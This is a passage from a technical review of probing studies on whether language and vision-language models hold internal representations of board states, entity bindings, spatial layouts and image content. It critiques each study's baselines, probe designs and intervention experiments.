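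Davis and colleagues' network shows a similar pattern. According to the January 2026 preprint of their article, edits worked best at layers 3 to 7 of 12 and less well at deeper layers. The probe was most accurate at layers 7 and 8 (95%) and was still 94% accurate at the last layer. A board can therefore remain easy to decode after it has stopped having much effect on the output. Davis and colleagues explain that early edits fail because the network hasn't yet represented the board, and late edits fail because the network has already used it.

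These comparisons suggest that chess networks may use the board in their middle layers, while the last layer contains a copy that has little further effect. This would reconcile the results, but it is an inference from separate experiments. No one has shown it in the networks Balogh and Jelasity studied, and they didn't edit activations at any layer. Davis and colleagues' network is the closest comparison because it has the same depth and width and uses nearly the same tokens, but it was trained on many more games.

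On the present evidence, the edits are a better guide to whether a network uses its board than measurements at the last layer. They change the board early enough to affect the network's output, and Karvonen's edits produced moves that are legal only on the edited board. Balogh and Jelasity's conclusion is justified for the last layer but not for the network as a whole. This objection does not affect their soundness results, which limit what the edits can show. Karvonen, like Davis and colleagues, mostly edited positions from human games, so a network might use its board in those positions but rely on unreliable shortcuts in the strange positions that a hostile opponent creates.

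### An experiment that would decide

Balogh and Jelasity have released their networks, so other researchers could test them as follows:

1. Train linear probes at every layer, with separate probes for white's and black's turns.
2. Choose the strength of the edit for each layer on one set of games, and test it on another. The strength should also depend on the length of the game, because Davis and Sukthankar, in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, found that longer inputs need weaker edits.
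3. Edit one layer at a time, changing pieces so as to open or block moves by other pieces. Score only those moves, and compare the results with those of random vectors of the same length.
4. Repeat the test in positions where the strongest opponent is about to force an illegal move.

If edits to the middle layers change these moves correctly but edits to the last layer don't, the networks use a board that Balogh and Jelasity's measurements didn't detect. If the probes decode the board well but edits do no better than random vectors at any layer, Balogh and Jelasity's conclusion will be much stronger.

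The positions before an illegal move could also help explain why the networks fail. Suppose a network outputs a rook move through an occupied square, and a probe on a middle layer labels that square as empty. If correcting the square in the network's activations makes it output a legal move, the mistake came from its representation of the board. If the decoded board was already correct, the network must have misapplied the rules or selected the move in some other way.

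## Spatial layouts and situations described in text

A short program can replay an Othello or chess game and label every square, but this is rarely possible for a situation described in text. A story might mention a chest and a key without making clear whether the chest is locked or what else is in the room, so no complete list of state variables exists. Researchers also have to work out what each sentence implies. If someone takes the key out of a chest that held nothing else, the chest is now empty, even if the text never mentions the chest again.

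Most researchers generate the text from a small simulated world. They choose a few objects and properties, track the true state with a program, and turn the state and its changes into sentences. In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) give this approach a formal basis. They use a causal model to describe how the training text arose, then ask whether the network has learned to represent that model's hidden variables. Their test case is navigation on a simulated grid.

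Without a simulation, people have to check each fact by hand. Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues (2026) did this in *PRAGWORLD* for yes-or-no questions about conversations. They also made small changes to the conversations, such as swapping two objects. Llama-3.1-8B answered 74% of the questions correctly for the original conversations and 72% for the altered ones, but it got an original and all its altered versions right in only 49% of cases. A model can therefore answer most questions correctly without reliably keeping track of the situation.

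### Beakers and text adventures

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) probed BART and T5, language models in which an encoder reads the whole text and a decoder writes the continuation. The encoder has no causal mask, so its vector for an early word can reflect later sentences.

In the first dataset, Alchemy, each text lists the contents of several beakers, then gives instructions to pour, drain or mix them. The second, TextWorld, contains computer-generated text adventures with rooms, containers and objects. Each fact in TextWorld can be true, false or unknown, because the player may not have explored everything yet.

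The probe is a linear map trained to predict what a beaker holds at the end of an Alchemy text. Its input is the average of the activations for the words that first described the beaker, so it has to recover the final contents from the description of the initial ones. Each possible answer is written as a sentence, such as "the second beaker has 2 green", and the encoder's vectors for that sentence are also averaged. Training teaches the probe to match the input to the vector for the right answer.

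The table gives the percentage of entities (or pairs of entities, for relations) for which every fact was right.

| Source | Alchemy | TextWorld |
|---|---|---|
| T5, pretrained and fine-tuned on the dataset | 75.5 | 96.9 |
| T5, pretrained only | 74.1 | 94.3 |
| Network trained only on the dataset | 62.8 | 81.2 |
| Untrained network | 64.9 | 74.5 |
| Assuming that nothing changed | 62.7 | 74.1 |
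| Always choosing the most frequent final state | 32.4 | 81.8 |

In Alchemy, 62.7% of beakers ended with the contents they started with, so a probe that only repeated the initial description would score that much. The probe on T5 scored 75.5%. Even if it was right about every unchanged beaker, it must also have been right about at least a third of those that changed. The probe on the untrained network scored barely above 62.7%. T5 had evidently learned to update some of the states, mostly during its general pretraining. But the probe got every beaker right in only 14.3% of Alchemy texts.

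Li, Nye and Andreas then tested whether T5 and BART use these vectors. They wrote two texts with the same initial beakers. The first text ended with the first beaker being drained, and the second text ended with the second beaker being drained. They encoded both, then replaced the first text's vectors for the second beaker with those from the second text. The result should represent two empty beakers, although no single text produced it. With this edited encoding, T5's next instruction was possible with both beakers empty in 75.4% of cases, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unedited texts. For BART, the figure was 57.7%, compared with 20.4% and 16.1%.

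The swap shows that the decoder uses information in these vectors, but because it copied whole vectors, it doesn't show that the decoder uses the particular information the probe extracts. In the talk *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas (2024) suggested that such models probably attach to each object the latest text about it, along with what that text implies. The copied vectors might therefore have encoded "someone drained this beaker" rather than "this beaker is empty". The experiment couldn't distinguish the two, because the instruction was always to drain exactly what the beaker held. Draining two units from a beaker that holds four would distinguish them.

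*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) reports that teaching a language model the state of the beakers as well as the text made it better at modelling the instructions. An ordinary model must therefore have failed to capture or use some useful information about the state. Li, Nye and Andreas's experiments tested whether the state was decodable, learned and used, but not whether it was consistent.

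In most current language models, a causal mask prevents the activations at an object's first description from reflecting later events, so the updated state has to be elsewhere. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) looked for the contents of seven boxes in the activations of Llama-3.1-70B, using a separate yes-or-no probe for each of 100 objects. The probes could not decode the contents of all the boxes from the final token, but this result does not rule out decoding them from other positions. Accuracy can also be misleading here because most objects are absent from any given box. If each box holds three objects, a set of probes that answers "not present" for all 21 is right about 18 of them, or 86%, for any given box.

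### Who lives where

A probe that detects the words "Greg", "Laura", "nurse" and "physicist" still can't tell who has which job. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, solved this by looking for the link between a name and an attribute. They built on Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, who found that an activation can be split into a part for the word's content and a part that marks what it belongs with:

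activation = content vector + binding vector

If the text says that Greg is a nurse, "Greg" and "nurse" have corresponding binding vectors. Swapping Greg's and Laura's binding vectors makes the model answer as if they had swapped jobs.

Propositional probes turn this into a way of reading statements from activations. Feng and colleagues used Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions, and texts about two people. Each person has a country, an occupation and a favourite food, which makes six statements per text. The method has four steps:

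1. Train a linear probe for each kind of word (names, countries, occupations and foods). At each token, it outputs one of the known words or "none".
2. Take a text about two people and erase the binding information, by moving both people's binding vectors to their midpoint and doing the same for their attributes. The model now has to guess who lives where, so the right answer gets a probability of about 0.5.
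3. Push the name's activation in a direction x and the attribute's in a direction y, and measure how the probability F(x, y) changes. The matrix of second derivatives, H = ∇ₓ∇ᵧF, shows which pairs of directions restore the link. Its 50 strongest directions, out of 5,120, form the binding subspace.
4. In a new text, compare each attribute with each name inside this subspace, and assign the attribute to the name with the highest similarity.

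To check the subspace, they swapped only these 50 dimensions between two people in texts about three. The model's answers changed accordingly, even for the third person, although the subspace came from texts about only two. Swapping random subspaces did not have this effect. The similarity score in step 4 was less reliable and did not clearly separate the second person from the third.

The word probes were trained only on simple templates, and the whole method was then tested on short stories and Spanish translations of the same facts. The Jaccard index is the number of correct statements divided by the number of distinct statements in the true and decoded sets combined. If the method decoded all the words correctly but guessed their owners, three of six statements would be correct on average and three wrong, giving an index of 3/9, or 0.33. Random subspaces scored exactly 0.33 on the templates.

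| Text | Model's answers | Propositional probes |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates, after "Always answer the opposite." | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Short stories, after the same instruction | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish, after the same instruction | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Spanish, after training the model to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0.00 | 0.68 |

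Partly correct results still score well on the index. The probes got all six statements right in 97% of templates, 55% of stories and 26% of translations.

The misleading instruction roughly halved the score of the model's answers but hardly affected the probes. Feng and colleagues conclude that a model can represent its input faithfully and still answer unfaithfully. The result supports this, but the test is fairly easy. Giving the opposite answer still requires knowing the facts, so the instruction gives the model no reason to represent the story differently. Gender bias is a harder test. Even when a text stated people's genders, the model's answers leaned towards occupational stereotypes. The probes leaned the same way, though less strongly, so some of the bias had already affected which gender the model attached to each person.

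These experiments tested decodability and use. The comparisons do not fully support the claim that the binding was learned, because a rule that assigns each attribute to the nearest preceding name would do very well on the templates without any network. Feng and colleagues also report that their subspace partly captures the order of names and attributes. A text such as "Greg met Laura, who lives in Italy. He lives in Peru." would help separate order from ownership, because the first person named lives in the second country named. Their texts also contain no events, so the probes have not had to follow a change.

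### The cup, the book and the lamp

Probing for an object's position in a described room raises a similar problem, because the text usually names the relation. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) generated sentences from 61 household objects and six relations: above, below, left, right, in front and behind. They trained linear probes to identify the relation from the activations of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then tested the probes on objects left out of training. Accuracy was 100% at each of the three layers they report.

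Every sentence states the spatial relation that the probe has to predict. Leaving some objects out of the probe's training data doesn't fix this, because the same six relation words appear with the new objects. The probe's accuracy shows that the relation word can be decoded from the activations, but it is only weak evidence that the model represents a spatial layout.

A description of a layout can imply spatial relations that it doesn't state. For example, "the cup is left of the book, the book is left of the lamp" implies that the cup is left of the lamp. A probe trained to classify whether the cup is left or right of the lamp could succeed just by detecting that the only relation word is "left". The next table shows how to remove this clue.

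| Text | Relation words | Cup relative to lamp |
|---|---|---|
| The cup is left of the book. The book is left of the lamp. | left, left | left |
| The book is right of the cup. The lamp is right of the book. | right, right | left |
| The lamp is left of the book. The book is left of the cup. | left, left | right |
| The book is right of the lamp. The cup is right of the book. | right, right | right |

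When all four versions appear in equal numbers, the relation words alone don't predict whether the cup is left of the lamp. But in these four, the text mentions the cup before the lamp whenever the cup is on the left, so each version must also appear with its two sentences in reverse order. The cup is still always at one end of the row, so its position relative to the book gives its position relative to the lamp. Adding distances to the text removes this shortcut. If the cup is one step right of the book and the lamp is three steps right of the book, the cup is left of the lamp even though its own sentence contains "right".

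A good test would train the probe on all these types of text but leave out some sets of objects and some combinations of wording and layout, such as "right, right" with the cup on the left. If the probe still placed the cup correctly, it would have to be using something closer to positions along a line. Because of the mask, the researcher would also have to probe a token after the second sentence.

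Tehenan and colleagues offer two further kinds of evidence, the first of which is geometric. When they reduced the probes' directions to three dimensions, opposite relations pointed in nearly opposite directions. In two dimensions, the sum of "above" and "right" nearly matched the direction for "diagonally above and right", with an average cosine similarity of 0.99 across four such combinations. In the full activation space, the average was only 0.40. The phrase for a diagonal also contains both simple words, so adding word vectors could produce the same pattern. The study doesn't test static vectors for the relation words, which would be the obvious baseline.

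In the second test, they added the direction for a relation to the last token's activation and asked the model where the object was. Out of 100 cases per relation, the model named the intended one in all 100 for "above", "below" and "left", 79 for "right", 62 for "in front" and 5 for "behind", or 74.3% overall. The edit affects the output, but pushing an activation towards a word can make the model produce that word whether or not it represents any positions. A better test would change the cup's relation to the book and then ask about the lamp. The study therefore tested decodability and use more for relation words than for a layout.

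### Longer chains of relations

In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models about objects that no single sentence connects. In one task, the model was given 3 to 10 relations and had to work out where the last object was relative to the first. In a second, it had to give the direction after a series of turns, and in a third, the coordinates after a series of moves, rotations and other operations. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B in English, Chinese and Arabic. The models chose from four possible answers per question without writing out their reasoning.

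The table gives the English results for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen.

| Task | Best linear probe, R² | Layer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative position | 0.37 | 19 | 49% |
| Direction after turns | about 0 | none | 28% |
| Final coordinates | 0.40 | 20 | 62% |

(For coordinates, the text of the study gives an R² of about 0.25 near layer 16, which conflicts with its own table.)

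Counting direction words might also produce an R² of 0.37, so that score may not indicate a partial map. In the study's sample question, B is left of A, C is behind B, D is behind C and E is right of D. "Left" and "right" cancel, leaving "behind" twice, and "behind" is the correct answer for E relative to A. Counting works here because every relation lies on the path from A to E. In other questions, some relations lie off the path and add noise to the count.

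We can estimate how well counting would do overall. Each relation is one step in a random direction, and each new object attaches to a randomly chosen earlier one. With 3 to 10 relations in equal proportions, a question has 6.5 on average, of which about 2.8 lie on the path. The best linear prediction from the total of all the steps then has

R² = 2.8 / 6.5 ≈ 0.43

This is higher than the probes' scores for relative position, which reached 0.37 for Qwen and 0.38 for Llama in English. If the questions follow the procedure that An and colleagues describe, their probes may have found only a count of relation words. The study reports no results from a word-count baseline or an untrained network, so it tests whether positions are decodable but not whether the model learned to work them out.

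For the instruction-tuned Qwen, probe scores rose through the middle layers and fell sharply in the last ones. An and colleagues infer that the model builds spatial information and then fails to carry it through to its answer. The decline alone can't establish this because, as in the chess networks, the model may already have used the information before the last layers. The version of Qwen without instruction tuning instead scored best at the last layer listed.

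The relationship between probe accuracy and answer accuracy is also hard to judge. Llama's probes did about as well as Qwen's, but Llama answered only 4% of the English questions about relative position correctly. Random guessing would give 25%, so most of Llama's failures probably come from the answer format rather than its grasp of space.

To test whether the model uses the decoded positions, the researchers copied in activations from a run in which one operation was different. In the coordinate task, the answers shifted towards the altered path, most strongly at layers 14 to 18. The copied activations also reflect the changed word itself, so this is better evidence that those layers matter than that the model uses a decoded position. Removing the most important spatial features of a sparse autoencoder lowered accuracy by 14.5% on coordinates and 29% on directions. The 29% figure is hard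 to interpret because the model was already close to guessing on directions.

### Maps learned from local descriptions

A layout can also be described across many training texts instead of in one prompt. In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025) placed 1,024 invented locations on a grid of 100 by 100 kilometres. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on sentences that gave the distance and compass bearing between two locations, but never coordinates. Unlike the names of real cities, the invented names had no earlier associations that a probe could exploit.

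After training on 80% of the pairs, the model predicted the distances for the remaining pairs with an average error of 0.11%. A probe with two hidden layers then decoded the coordinates of locations it had not been trained on, with an average error of 1.2 kilometres. The same kind of probe was off by 39 kilometres when applied to the model before this training, and its R² was slightly below zero. Distances between the locations' activations also correlated strongly with distances on the map, which is useful support because measuring this correlation requires no probe.

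This is clear evidence that the map was decodable and learned. But exact distances and bearings nearly determine the map, so training on them comes close to teaching the state directly. In a second experiment, Xia and colleagues used a less direct source, training the original model only on descriptions of shortest routes. The probe's average error was then 11.3 kilometres, with an R² of 0.89.

They did not edit the decoded coordinates, and they say it remains unclear how the model uses the map. One of their experiments gives some indirect evidence that it does use the map. They trained two models on routes that avoided 200 of the locations, then asked both for routes between those locations. The model that had first learned the map started its routes an average of 5.3 kilometres from the right place, compared with 49.3 kilometres for the model that had not, though neither found any exact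 shortest routes.

The model also handled detours poorly, choosing a usable road only 12% of the time after the researchers replaced one road in a correct route with another. A probe could locate the model to within about 3 kilometres at each step of an ordinary journey, but the model's tracking of its position apparently depended on following familiar routes.

Mazes are a smaller version of the same problem, with a complete record of which cells connect. Tehenan and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ivanitskiy and colleagues, on transformers trained to solve mazes, as evidence that networks can infer such layouts from text. In that study, a linear probe reconstructed the maze from the activation of a single token. This shows that the maze can be decoded from the activation. Since the input already lists the maze's connections, the notable result is that the network gathers them into one vector.

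## Models that take images: finding where spatial information is lost

When a model's input is a photograph rather than a written description, a probe can't succeed just by detecting words such as "left" and "behind". But the pixels already determine where each object appears in the picture, so decoding that position from the network's activations shows only that the network has kept it. This is weaker evidence than decoding the state of a board from a network that was given a list of moves.

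Models that answer questions about images often get simple questions wrong. Much of the research on these models uses probes to find the stage at which the necessary information is lost.

### From patches to words

A vision-language model usually has three parts. The vision encoder, normally a transformer, divides the image into small squares called patches and computes an activation for each. The connector, a small network also known as a projector or merger, converts these activations into input vectors for the language layers, and often combines neighbouring patches. The language layers process the image vectors together with the question and produce the answer. The image usually comes before the question, so the causal mask prevents the image activations from depending on the question.

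To find where a fact is lost, researchers train the same kind of probe after the encoder, after the connector and after each language layer, then ask the model about the same images. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a "perceptual failure", in which a linear probe cannot decode the fact by the end of the model, from a "cognitive failure", in which the probe can decode it but the model answers wrongly.

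One study rendered street scenes that differed in a single fact and probed small models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Linear probes could tell whether an object was present from the middle of the encoder to the last language layer. They could not tell which way an object was facing in any model, although for nearby objects the arrangement of the encoder's activations sometimes revealed it. Probe accuracy fell quickly with the object's distance.

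### What the encoder keeps

In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models a picture of a grid of coloured squares and a number for each colour, and asked them to write out the grid as numbers. The colours were random, so a model could not infer a square's colour from the squares around it. The table shows the percentage of squares that two models and the probes on their encoders got right with three colours. Guessing would get 33% right.

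| Grid | Qwen3-VL-8B, answer | Qwen3-VL-8B, probe | InternVL3.5-8B, answer | InternVL3.5-8B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 69.6 | – | 97.9 | – |
| 9 × 9 | 40.0 | – | 65.1 | – |
| 12 × 12 | 34.6 | – | 35.7 | – |
| 20 × 20 | – | 99.9 | – | 100.0 |
| 32 × 32 | – | 100.0 | – | 100.0 |
| 48 × 48 | – | 72.3 | – | 98.8 |
| 64 × 64 | – | 54.8 | – | 69.3 |

The encoders keep the colours of grids much denser than those the models can copy. These probes read only the encoder's output, so they cannot show whether the loss occurs in the connector or in the language layers. Probing the connector's output would distinguish these two possibilities.

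Other results suggest that part of the problem arises when the models write out their answers. Both models' accuracy generally declined from left to right and from top to bottom, the order in which they write. Using ten colours instead of three raised Qwen's accuracy on 6 × 6 grids from 69.6% to 82.2%, but lowered the probes' accuracy on the densest grids. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models keep track of their position more easily when neighbouring squares differ. InternVL's largest version got only 39.6% of the squares right on 12 × 12 grids, compared with 46.2% for the next largest, even though the probe scored higher on the largest version's encoder.

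The convolutional probe in this study applies the same small network at every location. An ordinary probe on Qwen's whole image would have nearly 1.2 million inputs, from 1,024 patches with 1,152 numbers each. The convolutional probe instead resizes the map of activations to match the grid and reads one location at a time. Zhang and colleagues compare it to a linear classifier, but its 512 hidden units make it nonlinear. Memorization is not much of a concern, because 8,000 training images of 32 × 32 squares provide 8.2 million randomly coloured examples for about 590,000 weights.

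Sharing the weights limits the probe on dense grids. At 64 × 64, each patch contains four squares, and the probe can distinguish them only because resizing mixes in a little of the neighbouring patches. A probe with access to all four colours but not their positions could do no better than name the most common one, which would be right 59% of the time. The probe on Qwen scored lower than that. The drop at 64 × 64 may therefore reflect the design of the probe as much as a loss in the encoder. A probe with four outputs per patch, one for each corner, would settle this.

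An untrained encoder would be a useful baseline. On a 32 × 32 grid each patch has a single colour, and this kind of encoder first takes weighted sums of the patch's pixels. Even random weights would almost certainly turn three colours into three different vectors, so a perfect score doesn't show that the encoder learned anything. This matters if someone cites the score as evidence of a world model, but not if the aim is to find where information is lost, because then the information only has to be present.

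Zhang and colleagues instead compare each encoder with its version from before it was trained as part of a vision-language model. For Qwen's encoder, the earlier version scored only 75.4% on 32 × 32 grids. Its original training had apparently made the colours harder to read than they are in the pixels, and the later training reversed this.

### Which patches to read

A probe can read every patch separately, an average over the whole image, or an average over the patches that show one object.

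Averaging activations over the whole image can hide how things are arranged. For *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, a study of safety warnings on building sites, Zhou (2026) made 355 matched pairs of images by pasting the same worker into a photograph twice, once near an excavator and once far from it. Zhou kept both images of a pair in the same fold, averaged each layer's activations over all tokens, and trained a linear probe to distinguish near from far.

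In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the probe's AUROC reached about 0.70 in the encoder and 0.82 in the language layers. The language layers may work out the distance, but the difference could also come from averaging. The encoder might represent the worker and the excavator accurately in separate patches, and averaging those patches could blur the relation between them. In the language layers, the average also includes the question's tokens, where the model could have combined the two. Only a probe that reads the patches separately could show whether the distance was already easy to decode in the encoder.

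*CueClash* (Dan, 2026) averages activations over only the patches that cover a given object. This keeps the activations for different objects separate, but the object outlines come from the program that generated the scenes, so the probe receives a segmentation that the model has to compute from the image.

Averaging over an object can also miss information stored elsewhere. Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (*Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, 2026) trained linear probes on individual patches of diagrams with five labelled nodes joined by arrows. In Qwen3-VL-8B, they could decode a node's colour from patches near the node, and the number of arrows from almost any patch, including the blank background. In an older model, LLaVA-1.5, even information about a node was easier to decode from the background than from the node's own patches.

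The first probes that Yoshida and colleagues trained had learned a shortcut. A probe trained to predict the colour of node A instead predicted the colour in its own patch of the image. Node A was always in the same place in the test diagrams, so the probe for that patch scored 100% without identifying the node. The team fixed this by adding an equal number of training diagrams without a node A, labelled "absent".

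Their way of scoring layers can also inflate accuracy, because they compare the accuracy at the best patch with chance. With 200 test diagrams per layout, a guessing probe's accuracy on a yes-or-no fact has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so the best of 100 independent patches would reach about 59% by luck. Averaging over several layouts doesn't remove this inflation, because they choose the best patch anew for each layout. The true inflation could be smaller, since neighbouring patches are similar and a probe that answers "absent" loses points.

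This matters most for the facts in the study's title. Qwen3-VL-8B named the direction of an arrow correctly 53.9% of the time and detected two-step paths 55.9% of the time, where chance is 50%. The encoder probes for these facts also stayed close to chance. Probes on the words of the question did better for most facts, but only slightly better than chance for paths. So the evidence that signals are present is strong for colours, shapes and counts, but much weaker for the relations where the predictions fail. Choosing the patch on one set of diagrams and scoring it on another would make the comparison fair.

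### Why a probe can do better than the answer

When a probe succeeds but the model's answer is wrong, there are at least four possible explanations. The most obvious is that the model has the information but doesn't use it.

| Explanation | Test | Result to expect if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| The language layers do not use the information | Edit the fact in the image activations | The probe's output changes but the answer does not |
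| The probe does work that the model cannot do | Train a similar predictor on simple measurements of the image, and give the model the fact in words | The measurements predict as well as the activations, and the model still answers wrongly |
| The probe reads many patches, but the answer depends on one position | Train a probe on the last token of the prompt | The probe is much less accurate there |
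| The answer format fails | Compare the model's scores for the allowed answers, or ask in another form | The scores distinguish the cases even though the words do not |

**Unused information.** Yoshida and colleagues tested whether Qwen3-VL-8B uses the image patches where probes had scored above chance. They replaced the activations of those patches with an average activation, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from replacing the same number of random patches. At the input to the language layers, accuracy on node shapes fell by 52 points more than in the random control. The difference was 10 points halfway through the language layers and zero at the last layer tested, so the model uses these patches only early on. The test is uninformative about the direction of arrows, because accuracy was already at chance and could not fall further.

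A model may also use a fact but give it too little weight. Zhou asked two models whether the worker was in danger, allowing only the answers "HAZARD" and "SAFE". Qwen2.5-VL answered "HAZARD" for 74% of the images with a distant worker, but for only 11% of the same scenes without a worker. Adding a distant worker raised its score for "HAZARD" over "SAFE" by 1.48, and moving the worker next to the excavator raised it by a further 0.62. In InternVL3.5-8B, the increases were 3.26 and 1.03. The worker's presence therefore affected the score two to three times as much as the worker's distance did.

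Dan's scenes contain coloured blocks, balls, cylinders and cones on a flat floor. The model has to judge statements about them, such as whether a cube would fit through a gap. In half of the cases, the picture suggests the wrong answer. For example, a cube may look wider than the gap only because it is closer to the camera. A linear probe on Qwen3-VL-4B's image activations predicted how far away each object was with an R² of 0.93, but the model judged only 61.8% of the statements correctly.

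Dan gave the same kind of probe exact measurements of the picture, such as the pixel where each object meets the floor. The probe reached an R² of 0.87, and a nonlinear predictor reached 0.95. The activations therefore contain about as much information as the picture provides, in a convenient form. On statements for which the picture is misleading, excluding those about which object is closer, a probe on the last token was right 65.8% of the time, and the model's answers were right 51.0% of the time. A predictor that used only the measurements and the statement, without activations, was right 65.2% of the time, so the probe may simply have learned from its labels how to judge the statements.

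Dan also gave the models the objects' true floor coordinates as text instead of the picture. Qwen3-VL-4B was then right 53.0% of the time and the 8-billion-parameter version 55.8%, so they could not judge the relations even when they had the layout. The strongest closed models tested, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored 76% to 86% from the picture and 99% to 100% from coordinates with exact definitions. Their errors must therefore arise in working out the layout from the picture, but outside researchers can't probe these models. Researchers can probe the open models, but those also misjudge relations when given the layout, so they are a poor guide to what goes wrong in the closed ones.

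Zhou's probe needs a similar baseline. In the original procedure, the distant worker stood as far from the excavator as the picture allowed, so the worker may often have been near the picture's edge. A probe could learn to detect that position instead of the distance. The probe lost its advantage over Qwen's own answers on 140 unedited photographs, where its AUROC was 0.52, compared with 0.56 for the answers. This is a serious objection to Zhou's conclusion that the models encode the distance well enough and fail mainly in the decision.

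The model's answer comes from the last token of the prompt, so information in the patches has to reach that token to affect it. Zhou exchanged the last token's activations between the near and far images of each pair. At layer 26 of Qwen2.5-VL's 28 language layers, this reversed the difference between their hazard scores, which means some information about the worker's position had reached the last token. An edit to the patches would also fail to change the answer if that information never reached the last token, so this test should accompany any such edit.

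InternVL3.5 answered "HAZARD" for all 710 images, but it gave the nearer worker a higher hazard score in 73% of pairs. Measured by AUROC, which doesn't depend on a fixed threshold, its hazard scores reached 0.63, compared with 0.91 for a probe on its activations. For Qwen, the figures were 0.68 and 0.82. The fixed threshold between the two answer words therefore explains only part of the gap between the models' answers and the probes.

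When Dan asked Qwen3-VL-8B to map the scene from above by listing coordinates, 98% of the usable maps reversed near and far. The order was otherwise almost perfect, as if the model had copied each object's vertical position in the image. Anyone who compared these maps directly with the true layout would conclude that the model had no information about depth.

### Moving an object inside the model

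In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for where information about position moves from the image patches to the text tokens. They ran a model on a picture and its mirror image with the same question, then swapped some of the activations between the two runs. Swapping the activations at image patches changed the answer only in early layers, while swapping those at text tokens changed it in later layers. Swapping just those at the words that name the objects changed the answer only in a narrow band of middle layers.

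They then extracted a vector for each position without training a probe. They placed many objects in each of 16 places on a grid and recorded the activation of the object's name in the question. For place (i, j), the vector is

Δ(i, j) = average over objects of [activation with the object at (i, j) − that object's average over all 16 places]

Subtracting each object's average activation removes the word's meaning and leaves the part that depends on the object's location. The result resembles the binding vectors that Feng and Steinhardt found in text models.

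To test whether models use these position vectors, Kang and colleagues subtracted one position's vector from the activation at an object's name and added the vector for the mirrored position. Across 11 models, these edits reversed a median of about 64% of answers about real photographs, while random vectors of the same length reversed 29.5%. They report scaling each vector to five times the length of the activation it was added to, which would explain why random vectors reversed so many answers. The gap is still good evidence that the models use these directions to tell left from right.

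The evidence on depth is less clear. In LLaVA-1.5, adding the vector for a higher or lower position in the image also changed answers about which object was in front. Dan had mixed results from editing depth in the two Qwen3-VL models. Swapping two objects' depths in the image patches at early layers moved the scores for "true" and "false" in the right direction. At layer 12, a swap at four times the natural size reversed 7% to 9% of answers, compared with 2% to 3% for random edits. Editing depth at the objects' names didn't work, although a probe could decode depth there with an R² of 0.88.

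The two studies don't contradict each other, because they edited different relations in different models by different amounts. But neither shows that a model represents distance along the floor. In Dan's scenes, an object's distance and its vertical position in the picture have a correlation of −0.94 (the sign depends on whether rows are counted from the top or the bottom), so the model could be using vertical position alone. Repeating the edits on objects on pedestals would help separate the two, because a raised object appears higher without being further away.

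Kang and colleagues also used the position vectors to diagnose errors. When LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 confused left and right, the positions decoded from the objects' names tended to be wrong too. These errors therefore arose before the model reasoned about the words, unlike those in Zhou's account. Vision-language models probably lose spatial information at more than one stage.

### What is out of view

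In these experiments, the spatial fact being probed is nearly always visible in the picture. Reading it doesn't require the kind of tracking that Othello does, so even a perfect probe score is limited evidence of an implicit world model.

In a few of Dan's scenes, the question is whether two objects touch behind a third. Opus 5.5 recognized only 10% of these hidden contacts from the picture, but all of them from coordinates and an exact rule. Its score rose to 83% when the prompt included the fact that the test contained no near misses, though this gave it no more visual information. Dan doesn't claim that the picture is enough to determine whether the objects touch, so the low score may reflect reasonable caution.

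Video comes closer to tracking than still images do. Kang and colleagues extracted vectors for time from synthetic eight-frame videos, using the same method as for place. In LLaVA-Video, adding a later frame's vector to an object's name made the answer "after" more likely, and adding an earlier frame's vector made "before" more likely. The vector encodes when the object appeared, not where it is now, and all the frames remain in the input even if the object has left the picture by the end.

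A shell game would test tracking directly. A ball goes under one of two identical cups, the cups swap places, and the final frame looks the same wherever the ball is. The probe would read only the activations for that frame and predict whether the ball is on the left or the right. The number of swaps has to vary between videos, because if there were always one, the probe could predict the opposite of the starting side. If odd and even numbers are equally common, neither the starting side nor the number of swaps predicts the answer on its own, and a linear probe can't combine the two, just as it couldn't combine owner and turn in Othello.

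## Beyond a single decoded state: consistency and rules

In the shell game, swapping the same two cups twice returns the ball to where it started. A probe might decode the correct cup both after no swaps and after these two, even though the network makes different predictions in the two cases. Correct probe readings also don't show how the network computed the ball's position, because one general rule for updating the state and many local rules of thumb can give the same answers.

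### Routes that end at the same corner

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests consistency using a network's outputs, without a probe. It assumes the world is a deterministic finite automaton, which has a finite number of states and fixed rules that determine the next state from the current state and the next token.

Suppose four streets run end to end and join corners 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. A car starts at corner 0 and drives one street east (E) or west (W) at a time. It can't go west from corner 0 or east from corner 4.

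The routes E and EEW both end at corner 1, so a network that has learned the streets should allow the same continuations after either. This requirement is called *compression*, and a network fails it if it allows WEE after one route but not the other.

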